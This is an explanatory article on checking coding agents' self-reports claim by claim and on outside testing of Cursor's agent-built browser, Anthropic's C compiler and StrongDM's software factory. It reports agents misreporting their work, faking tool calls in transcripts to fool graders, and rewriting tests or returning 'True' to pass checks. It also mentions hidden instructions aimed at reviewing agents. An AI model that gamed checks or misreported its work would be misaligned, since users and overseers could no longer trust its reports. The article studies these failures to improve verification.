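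Inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of a shrinking number of episodes, so the number of false reports did not necessarily rise. Part of the growth in share may also reflect a change in which agents people used. Inaccurate self-reporting made up 27% of episodes with agents that run in a command-line terminal and 20% with agents inside a code editor, and terminal sessions became more common over the period. The share still rose within each group, but not by enough to rule out chance. The data are more consistent with agents improving faster at programming than at reporting, and do not establish that agents have become less truthful about their work.

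Tang and colleagues suggest that training may have this effect, because a test can score code automatically while honesty in a report is harder to measure. Developers can still train for honesty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that, in the company's own automated audit, the model was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had completed a task. The card also describes the model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, for example when it is told to say something false that it considers fairly harmless.

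### Checking a report claim by claim

Someone can check a work report without reading the code, provided that the records are available:

1. **Split the report into claims.** "Fixed and deployed, all tests pass" contains three claims, and each may need different evidence.
2. **Find the record behind each claim.** The checker needs the command, its full output, the revision it ran on and the conditions, such as which user was logged in or whether a stand-in replaced a real service. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), each claim must come with the location of its evidence. The verifier retrieves the evidence itself and rejects the claim if it finds nothing there.
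3. **Compare the wording with the record.** *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) lists several distinctions to look for, including planned versus executed, attempted versus succeeded, and read versus modified.
4. **Mark the claim.** It is supported if the evidence covers everything it asserts, contradicted if the evidence conflicts with it, and unsupported if the evidence settles neither.
5. **Rerun what matters.** The checker repeats the important commands on the final revision, in a fresh copy of the project. *Beyond the Text* (2026), which applies a similar method to research papers written by agents, has the checker define the expected observations before running anything. This makes it harder to reinterpret an awkward result afterwards.

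Suppose an agent repairs the invoice page and reports: "I added the missing owner check. All tests pass. Customers can now open only their own invoices, and the fix is live." A checker might mark this report as follows.

| Claim | What the records contain | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The page has an owner check | The edit, in the final commit | Supported |
| All tests pass | A run of 42 tests without failures, followed by another edit to the page | Unsupported |
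| Customers can open only their own invoices | Tests that log in only as Alice | Unsupported |
| The fix is live | A deployment log with the hash of an earlier commit | Contradicted |

The two unsupported claims may well be true. To find out, the checker would rerun the tests on the final commit and add one in which Bob requests Alice's invoice. The last claim requires a new deployment, after which the checker would check which commit the server is running.

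Edits made after the last test are easy to overlook. In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output in two development cases, but it had never run the version it delivered.

The same steps work for public statements about what agents have built, such as Cursor's, if the company publishes enough records.

The checks can be wrong too. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, rechecked ten fixes that a coordinating account on their multi-agent platform had announced as passed. They searched the file named in each announcement for the expected code and did not find it in four cases. They reported that 40% of the claims failed, but the code existed in all four cases. In two, it was in a different file. In the third, it was in a file with the right name but in a directory they had not searched. The fourth verdict could not be reproduced,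 because the code was in the files they had searched.

The expected code therefore turned up somewhere for all ten claims, although Lei and Lei did not run it to see whether it worked. Ten claims are also far too few to estimate a general failure rate. If they were a random sample from a larger set, the rate in that set could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Lei and Lei run the platform, and one of them operated the account that made the announcements, so it is unclear how much of the study, if any, concerns claims made by a model. The study's most useful lesson is that a checker should record exactly where and how it searched.

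### Automating the comparison

The reports that Yang and colleagues used to test their detector contained about six checkable claims each. A person could check that many for an important release, but not for a project with a new commit every minute. Yang and colleagues therefore built FaithDetector, which gives the model GPT-6 Astra a report and the records that precede it. The model lists the checkable claims, compares each with the records using the categories above, and returns a verdict with the evidence. As a baseline, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

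They used the labels from the second sample as the right answers. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Unfaithful claims flagged, of 484 | Faithful claims flagged, of 1,872 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 | 42 | 93.06% |
| Baseline | 289 | 78 | 80.42% |

The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

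Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding unfaithful claims and one for recognising faithful ones. FaithDetector scored 88.91% on the first and 97.21% on the second. It missed 63 unfaithful claims, while the baseline missed 195. Asking the same model to check systematically therefore made a large difference, although the experiment does not separate the effect of the categories from that of the rest of the procedure.

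Some of the remaining disagreements concern how strict a checker should be. One agent reported that installing a project's libraries had generated a lock file. The records showed that no such file existed beforehand and that the installation succeeded, which normally creates one. The human annotators accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had checked for the file afterwards. Both judgments are defensible, and a team deploying software to a hospital might prefer the stricter one.

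Advani's results for automated judges were much worse. Five models read the tau2-bench transcripts and judged whether the task had succeeded. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best combination of model and instructions reached 0.64. The judges tended to rate an attempt as successful when its closing message was confident. A simple statistical classifier trained on labelled examples did better. When it flagged a tenth of all attempts, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms.

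FaithDetector used a newer model and checked individual claims instead of asking for one overall verdict, which probably explains part of the difference. But the two studies also judged correctness differently. Advani compared the judges' verdicts with the final state of the database, while Yang and colleagues compared FaithDetector's verdicts with those of people who had read the same records. The 93.06% figure therefore measures how well FaithDetector agrees with careful readers, and a gap in the records could mislead both in the same way.

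### What the records cannot show

A detector that only reads records does not run the program. If no command tested what happens when Bob requests Alice's invoice, the detector may be able to mark a claim about that request as unsupported, but it cannot tell whether the page would show him the invoice.

Some events leave no trace in the agent's own log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a case where a mail server shows four emails with attachments from an agent's account, but the agent's log contains only three. The log has a valid digital signature, and each entry includes a hash of the one before. The signature can show that nobody altered the log after signing, but not that the log was complete. The paper classes the case as "undecidable" because the agent may have sent the fourth email by another route, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same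 account.

Detectors that examine an agent's claims also miss what the agent leaves out. In Smyth and colleagues' tests, agents did not disclose in 213 reviews that they had left files unread. An auditor could find those gaps only by comparing the report with the list of files the user had asked for. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) proposes a general version of this comparison, in which the parties commit to a set of expected records so that a missing one is noticeable. For a coding task, that set could come from the acceptance criteria and the required tests.

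### Why an unfaithful claim need not be a lie

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to mislead. None of these studies' definitions requires that belief or that intent. Smyth and colleagues ask only whether the agent's report contradicts its own records, and Yang and colleagues also count claims that go too far beyond the records. The agent that pushed to the wrong repository seems to have been mistaken about where its work had gone, since it needed several attempts to find out even after the user objected.

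*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) collects 547 incidents from public complaints about coding agents. According to one user, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed a configuration file after being told to add new code without modifying anything that already existed. When the user objected, the model said that it had undone the change and that a comparison of the files showed no differences, but the change was still there. Even if this account is accurate, it doesn't show whether the model misread the output, assumed its command had worked, or knew its statement was false.

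Training could produce such claims without any intention to deceive. If the people or programs that grade an agent see only its final message, a confident report may earn a better score than an honest account of unfinished work. Smyth and colleagues also consider whether the training tasks are so easy that the agent always finishes them. In that case, completing the work and reporting it complete always occur together in training, and the difference appears only when the agent meets a harder task. Their experiment cannot determine which explanation is right.

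OpenAI attributed false claims by its model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by giving models impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. But Smyth and colleagues found that the later GPT-5.6 models misled users in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, so the remedy either did not carry over to this kind of task or was too weak.

The agent's intention hardly matters to a decision about one pull request, because the merge is missing whether or not the agent meant to mislead. It matters more to how far a team can trust the records, since an agent trying to satisfy a checker may change the log that would have exposed a mistaken agent's error. Smyth and colleagues cite a case reported by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which agents tested ways to tamper with transcripts they expected a grader to inspect. At least 96 of roughly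 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The test results, commit hashes and deployment logs that a checker relies on should therefore come from a separate machine that the agent cannot write to.

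## Case reports of large programs built without code review

In early 2026, three companies described large programs that coding agents had written without human code review. Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in agents, presented a web browser in January. In February, Anthropic presented a C compiler, and StrongDM, which sells security software, described a "software factory" in which people neither write nor review code. Outsiders tested the browser and the compiler, and a few had visited the factory.

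### Cursor's browser

On 14 January, the Cursor engineer Wilson Lin announced in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents had worked for close to a week on a browser "from scratch" and had written over a million lines of code. Lin ran the project, called FastRender. His post linked to the source code and showed the browser's output, but it did not specify a revision or include build instructions. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote on X that the browser "kind of works", and his post drew over six million views, according to Goldman's *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (2026).

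*Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reports that an outside developer tried to build the browser two days after the announcement, and the compiler stopped with 34 errors. The developer checked the last 100 commits and found none that compiled cleanly. Cursor had also merged recent pull requests while the project's automatic checks were failing. embedding-shapes proposed that anyone who says they have built a browser should at least have one that compiles and can display a trivial web page.

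The same post concedes that Cursor never explicitly said the browser worked. Readers inferred that from a picture. Lin's announcement was mostly about the amount of code and the number of agents, so someone checking each claim might have marked nearly all of them as supported.

Lin, posting as wilsonzlin on the discussion site Hacker News, replied that there had been some build errors, which were now resolved. The failing check had not been a standard one, and it had also changed. A reader asked whether an agent or a person had made the repairs. Others found that Cursor's agent had at least some part in one repair, but they could not settle the question.

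The project had build instructions within days of the announcement. Willison's post *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, named after Lin's, lists the commands he used to get a working browser window on a Mac. Google's home page looked mostly correct, but the buttons had the wrong style and a huge plus sign floated near one of them. On Willison's own site, a closing quotation mark appeared several times instead of once. He called the results very impressive.

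### Why the commits were broken

Cursor let its agents commit code that did not compile. When it had required every commit to be fully correct, a single typo could halt the whole system, because many agents left their own tasks to fix the same mistake and got in each other's way. Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that agents worked much faster once they could leave small errors for others to fix, and that the error rate stayed "small and constant". He says the browser was a test of how to coordinate agents and was never meant for outside use.

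This explanation could account for the failed builds even if agents fixed each mistake within minutes. Suppose that an average of five mistakes are awaiting repair at any moment, and that they arise independently. The chance that a given commit contains no unrepaired mistakes is then e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, so almost no version would compile.

The system also peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. At that pace, 100 commits cover six minutes of work, although the last commits before the check may have come more slowly. The failed builds are therefore good evidence that the public version was broken, but weak evidence for embedding-shapes' suspicion that the browser had never compiled.

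Lin concludes that such a system needs a final "green" branch, where an agent regularly takes a snapshot of the project and repairs it before release. Cursor's announcement did not point to such a snapshot.

### Naming the revision and the command

The failed builds and Willison's working window do not contradict each other, because they concern different revisions. In a project that changes this fast, "the browser works" has no definite meaning until someone names the revision. A checkable version of the claim would need only three commands (the commit hash here is invented):

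```
git checkout 4f1c9ae
git submodule update --init vendor/ecma-rs
cargo run --release --locked --features browser_ui --bin browser
```

The first command selects the revision, the second fetches a component that the project keeps separately, and the third uses Rust's build tool, cargo, to compile and start the browser. The `--locked` option makes the build fail if it needs library versions other than the recorded ones. Given these commands, the operating system used and a picture of the expected result, anyone could check the claim in the time it takes to compile the browser.

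Willison's published commands lack the first line. They download the newest version, so a reader who follows them today may get a different browser from the one Willison saw.

The program's size is uncertain unless the revision is specified. Lin put it at over one million lines, Willison later at about 1.6 million, and Truell at more than three million.

*Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) makes precise claims about a later project, in which agents spent about 66 hours in August building software that draws WebGL, a web standard for 3D graphics. The paper names the exact build it tested and the official conformance tests it used, which have 835 pages for the first version of the standard and 1,184 for the second. It can therefore also report changes between named revisions, such as one in which 39 failing pages of the second set began to pass and five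 passing pages began to fail.

### What the browser's checks could see

In the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin describes three sources of feedback for FastRender's agents. The agents could read the official web standards, which Cursor had copied into the project. The Rust compiler rejected many kinds of mistake. Early in the project, the agents compared screenshots of their pages with reference images.

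A screenshot shows little about how a page behaves. Lin demonstrated the browser with JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, switched off. One of the agents had disabled it because the JavaScript engine was unfinished. GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN still loaded and were usable, though slow.

Screenshots also don't show whether a program is well designed. In the discussion with wilsonzlin, a browser developer objected that the loop that redraws the page did not follow web standards, and called the result "a uniquely bad design" that could never support a real browser engine. Lin maintained that the agents were building real, complex systems, even if the browser still fell short.

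Software Improvement Group, a company that sells code analysis, examined FastRender's design with static tools in *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026). It rated the browser's maintainability at 1.3 out of 5, among the worst 5% of systems it sees, and estimated that changes would take about four times as long as in a well-built system. The company says it did not attempt browser conformance tests, so the score does not measure how well FastRender displays pages.

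The number of lines was a poor measure of what the agents had achieved. Cursor's critic later built a browser by directing a single agent for three days. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that this browser has 20,000 lines and displays web pages without any outside Rust libraries. The two browsers may differ greatly in what they can display, and no one seems to have compared them on the same tests. But since 20,000 lines are enough for a simple browser, a company could hardly use a million lines as evidence that its browser works.

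### Anthropic's C compiler

The compiler project began with a much better oracle. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how he asked 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler in Rust that could compile the Linux kernel. The agents had no internet access. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000.

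Each agent worked in its own container, chose the next obvious problem, merged its changes and started again. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests. He wrote that the check on the agents' work has to be nearly perfect, or they will solve the wrong problem. He collected existing compiler test suites, wrote build scripts for open-source programs, and added tests when he saw the agents make a new kind of mistake. Late in the project, new features began to break old ones, so he added automatic checks that blocked changes that broke existing features.

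The test suites had many independent tests, so each agent could work on a different failure. The kernel was one enormous task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this with GCC, a mature C compiler, as the reference program:

1. The test program chooses a random small part of the kernel's files for Claude's compiler and compiles the rest with GCC.
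2. It combines all the files into one kernel and tries it.
3. If the kernel works, the fault is not in the files that Claude's compiler handled.
4. If the kernel fails, the test program recompiles some of those files with GCC and tries again, which narrows down the search.

If Claude's compiler handled 64 files and miscompiled exactly one, switching half of the remaining candidates back to GCC on each attempt would identify that file in six more attempts. Each agent starts with a different random selection of files, so the agents tend to find different bugs and can work in parallel.

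The search is harder when two files work separately but fail together, because halving the list may separate them, and both halves then appear to work. Carlini also needed delta debugging, which searches systematically for a small combination of files that still fails.

This is a variant of differential testing that checks only whether the finished kernel works, rather than comparing what the two compilers produce for each file. The difference matters for unreviewed code because an error in a part of the kernel that the trial never used would go unnoticed.

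### A 99% pass rate and its limits

The finished compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three processor families, as well as the database SQLite and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture tests", a collection of C programs meant to strain a compiler.

Carlini also listed the compiler's limitations. To start Linux on ordinary PC processors, it still needed GCC for a small piece of 16-bit code, because its own version was nearly twice the permitted size. Its assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, so the demonstration used GCC's. It failed to compile some projects. The programs it produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with every optimisation switched off. Carlini had tried hard to remove several of these limitations, but new features and fixes kept breaking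 what already worked.

Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM and the C compiler Clang, made a more serious criticism. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) judged the program a competent textbook implementation and a real milestone, but thought that several of its designs served to pass tests instead of solving the general problem. For example, C programs begin by including header files, which describe the functions that the operating system provides. Real header files are hard to process, and according to Lattner, the compiler apparently avoids them, and its own code includes the parts its tests need. A program that needs anything else from those headers may fail. He expected the compiler to generalise poorly beyond its test suite, and thought its list of reported bugs confirmed this.

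Another compiler writer tried unusual C programs from his own book. The compiler handled rare features such as complex numbers, but it also accepted many programs that it should have rejected, such as ones that do arithmetic on whole data structures or declare two variables with the same name in the same scope. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) attributes these missed errors to the model's training data, which consists mostly of programs that compile. The choice of tests is an equally good explanation, because a suite of valid programs can't show whether a compiler rejects invalid ones. Shape of Code points out that a free collection of tests for such errors exists.

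The same writer found code for a standard optimisation, which computes a repeated expression only once, but saw no sign that it did anything in the few programs he tried. A test that compares only the results of compiled programs can't detect whether the optimisation works, because a program prints the same answer with or without it.

### Random tests of the compiler

Random testing gave the clearest measure of how far the 99% figure could be trusted. John Regehr's research group developed two tools, Csmith and YARPGen, that generate random C programs to find miscompilations, in which a compiler produces an incorrect program without reporting an error. YARPGen predicts what each program should print, but Csmith users have to compare the results of two compilers. Regehr (2026) reports that in a test someone had posted on the project's page, Claude's compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs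 and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs.

The compiler fails about 1% of a fixed set of tests, but it failed 14% of one set of random programs generated by Csmith. That set was small, so the compiler's true failure rate on Csmith programs could be anywhere from about 8% to 22%. The two percentages also measure different things, because random programs combine features in ways that handwritten tests rarely do. Still, a user who expected the compiler to fail on only 1% of new programs would have been badly misled.

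Regehr then ran YARPGen in a loop. He reduced each failing program to a few lines and asked another company's agent, OpenAI's Codex, to fix the compiler and add a test. One reduced program divides 3,357,492,005 by 3. The first number fits into 32 bits only if the compiler treats it as unsigned, or never negative. Ten of the 11 bugs he fixed this way involved confusing signed with unsigned numbers or one size of number with another. Regehr considers them basic mistakes, the kind someone would make without reading the C standard closely.

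After the 11 fixes, about 200,000 new YARPGen programs and about 200,000 Csmith programs revealed no miscompilation. The Csmith result is more informative because Regehr had used only YARPGen to find bugs for Codex to fix, so Csmith served as a hidden test. The fixes had removed errors that Csmith could find, even though Codex had never seen a Csmith failure. By the 3/*n* rule, 200,000 passes put the failure rate for such programs below about 0.0015%, or one in 67,000.

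This makes Lattner's prediction look somewhat too pessimistic, at least for the part of C that the two tools cover. Regehr notes that the compiler could have been too specialised for its original tests to be fixed with a reasonable number of repairs, but it was not. However, the compiler also accepts some invalid programs. The tools cannot find these errors because they generate only valid programs, and Regehr assumes that more bugs remain outside their scope.

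Regehr did not read the fixes either, and wrote that he didn't know whether they were good in any sense beyond seeming to work. But his judgment still mattered once, when he had reduced a test program so badly that the C standard no longer defined its behaviour. Codex went badly wrong trying to "fix" the compiler to handle the program, and Regehr threw that work away.

Three weeks later, Regehr (2026) argued in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* that people cannot trust a model when it has the option of doing something poorly. He proposes removing that option with automatic checks. He believes that the compiler would not have had these bugs if its original tests had included Csmith and YARPGen, and that a check on the speed of the code it produced would have led to much better optimisation.

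Agents have since built a compiler with far stronger checks. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that it translates programs correctly. Agents ported it to the language Lean in six weeks, and the new version has its own correctness theorem. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) also compares the two compilers' intermediate code after each of nine stages of translation. The code was byte-for-byte identical on all 18,807 programs in the main comparison. This method would expose an optimisation that does nothing, which comparing printed results would miss.

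The finished programs gave different results in 37 of 22,062 test records. Two of these involved behaviour that C leaves undefined, and 35 mixed code from two compilers with different conventions. The theorem depends on a formal description of C in Lean. These tests do not check that description, so the project compares it with the original in separate audits.

### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM had no reference program to copy. Its three-person AI team began work in July 2025 and set out its method in February 2026. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, by the company's co-founder and technology chief (McCarthy, 2026), describes rules that forbid people to write or review the code. Another guideline calls for spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on model use.

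The agents did not get far until the team added tests, and then they began to take shortcuts. A function that always returns "true" passes any test that expects "true". StrongDM's software helps to manage who may use which services, where such a shortcut might look like this:

```python
def may_open(user, document):
    return True
```

A test that Alice can open her own document would pass even if everyone else could open it too. Adding more tests helped only partly, because agents could rewrite tests stored with the code to match what the code did.

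The team therefore turned to scenarios, which describe a complete piece of work from a user's point of view. A scenario might follow a new employee who gets access to two services, changes department and finally leaves. StrongDM often stores the scenarios outside the codebase, for the same reason that other teams hide tests from their agents. A language model judges the results, partly because StrongDM's own products contain agents whose behaviour varies from run to run. The team calls its measure satisfaction:

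satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user ÷ all observed runs

An average satisfaction score can conceal a serious fault. Suppose a team that sells security software runs 200 scenarios five times each, and in one scenario a former employee always keeps access to the company's files. If every other run succeeded, satisfaction would be 99.5%. The team would need to look at which runs failed, however high the score.

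Scenarios also need services to run against. StrongDM's agents built working imitations of Slack, Google Docs and four other services. The team calls these imitations the Digital Twin Universe. They let the team run thousands of scenarios an hour without usage limits or fees, and test failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services.

The outside evidence for this case comes from Willison, who visited the factory in October 2025 with a small group of guests and described it in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (2026). After three months, the team already had working imitations of half a dozen services and many simulated users. He was impressed, but a demonstration can't show how many faults reach customers. McCarthy's account gives no satisfaction scores, defect counts or record of incidents. StrongDM has released one product of its method, a database of about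 32,000 lines of code that stores agents' conversations, which others can at least build and attack.

### Builders and judges with the same blind spots

*Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, a commentary from Stanford Law School, objects that the factory uses the same class of technology to write the code and to decide whether it works. Human testers are useful because their assumptions differ from the programmer's, and this difference shrinks when one model does both jobs. The commentary concludes that varied tests can't fully remove the risk that the system that writes the code and the one that tests it will miss the same fault.

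The imitation services add to this risk. Suppose a service's documentation says that deleting a user ends their access, but open sessions actually continue for an hour. Agents that rely on the documentation would build the mistake into both the product and the imitation, so every scenario would pass.

StrongDM has a partial answer. Jay Taylor, who created the imitations, explained that his team requires them to work with the most popular public client libraries, the packages that programmers use to connect to each service. Willison quotes his aim as "100% compatibility". These libraries are independent of StrongDM's agents and work with the real services, so they serve as an external oracle. But they mainly test whether an imitation can interpret requests and reply in the right form. A library could accept the reply "user deleted" even if the user is still logged in.

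*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should replace human reviewers, but acknowledges that a model may miss the kind of flaw it tends to write. It recommends that several independent reviewing agents, possibly based on different models, all agree before a change is accepted. It also warns that an attacker could hide instructions to these agents in the code, a danger it describes as unsolved.

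The benefit of requiring reviewers to agree depends on how accurate they are and how much their errors differ. Suppose three reviewers each accept 80% of wrong implementations, much like the lenient models in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment. If their errors are independent, all three will accept 51% of the wrong implementations, but if they all miss the same errors, they will still accept 80%. Stricter reviewers would accept less wrong code but reject more correct code, and requiring all of them to agree would increase those rejections further.

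A team can also test how reliable a model is as a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark for agents that review code, makes this comparison for its panel of three models. A similar comparison on a sample of scenarios would show how often StrongDM's judge accepts results that a customer would not. McCarthy's account does not mention such a comparison.

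StrongDM's new products have no older program to check against, but some projects do. *Agent Trajectories as Evidence for Software Quality Assurance* (2026) describes a migration of more than a million lines from COBOL, a language from around 1960, to Java. It makes the same point that agents' tests may share their code's assumptions, and suggests checking the agents' recorded decisions against sources such as the old program's behaviour.

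### Who answers for the code

The second objection concerns who is responsible for failures, and it would remain even if the factory's code were excellent. If an access-control product fails because of an error that no person saw, responsibility might lie with the engineers who designed the factory, the company that supplied the model or the company that sold the product. Stanford Law School argues that existing rules rest on the assumption that somebody looked at the work. A customer who asked how the vendor built the software would learn that agents wrote it and that its satisfaction score was high enough, but would have no standard for judging that answer. The licence terms disclaim liability in the same words as before.

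Lattner replies that responsibility never moves to the tool. At his company, engineers must understand and validate what an agent writes as thoroughly as what they write by hand. This keeps a person accountable, but it requires the human review that the factory skips for speed and that StrongDM's rules forbid.

A vendor could instead take responsibility for results. A Stanford Law School commentary describes a possible warranty tied to satisfaction scores or to the range of scenarios tested, but says that no company is known to offer one and that insurers and investors would resist. Such a warranty seems a better answer than a signature from someone who has not read the code, because the vendor would pay for the faults its checks missed. But payment would not explain a failure, and the commentary's greatest worry is that after years without reading code, nobody will know why the software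 failed or how to repair it. Regehr's repairs are some evidence that repair would still be possible, since an agent fixed a compiler that neither he nor, apparently, anyone else fully understood.

### What each project had for an oracle

| | Cursor's browser | Anthropic's compiler | StrongDM's factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main oracle | Web standards, the Rust compiler and screenshots | Existing test suites and GCC | Scenarios that a model judges |
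| Independence from the agents | High for the standards, but agents had to interpret them | High | Low, except for the client libraries |
| Outside check | Builds, a short trial and static analysis | Random tests and expert reading | A visit |
| Faults it revealed | Broken revisions, display errors and a poor design | Miscompilations, missing error messages and an optimisation without effect | None reported |

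The check on StrongDM found nothing, but it was too weak to suggest that the company's software has fewer faults. Outsiders could run two of the programs, and both had faults that the original announcement did not mention.

The compiler had the most independent oracle and produced the strongest evidence. It also had an advantage that few projects share, because people had spent decades writing tests for C compilers, and Lattner believes that the source code of GCC and LLVM was in the model's training data. Web browsers also have public standards and open-source predecessors. A company that wants an invoice page has neither, so it must write its own rules for who may see which invoice.

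### Projects that nobody published

These cases show that agents could write programs of this size in early 2026, with models that newer ones have since overtaken, but not how often such projects succeed. Even if all three had been complete successes and a random sample, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 63%, since at that rate three projects in a row would still succeed 5% of the time.

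The case reports are also a biased sample, because each company chose what to announce and had a reason to favour impressive results. Cursor sells agents, Anthropic sells the model, and StrongDM encourages others to adopt its method and use its tools. A company that tried the same approach and abandoned it would have little reason to write about it.

The published accounts do include some failures, but those Carlini and Lin describe came on the way to a result they could show. Carlini had given the same task to earlier models and reports that Claude Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real-world project. Lin describes several ways of organising agents that did not work, including one in which 20 agents achieved only as much as two or three would have, because they spent most of their time waiting for each other.

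Outsiders found the other faults because Cursor and Anthropic had published their source code. If Cursor had kept its repository private, nobody outside the company could have tried to compile those 100 commits.
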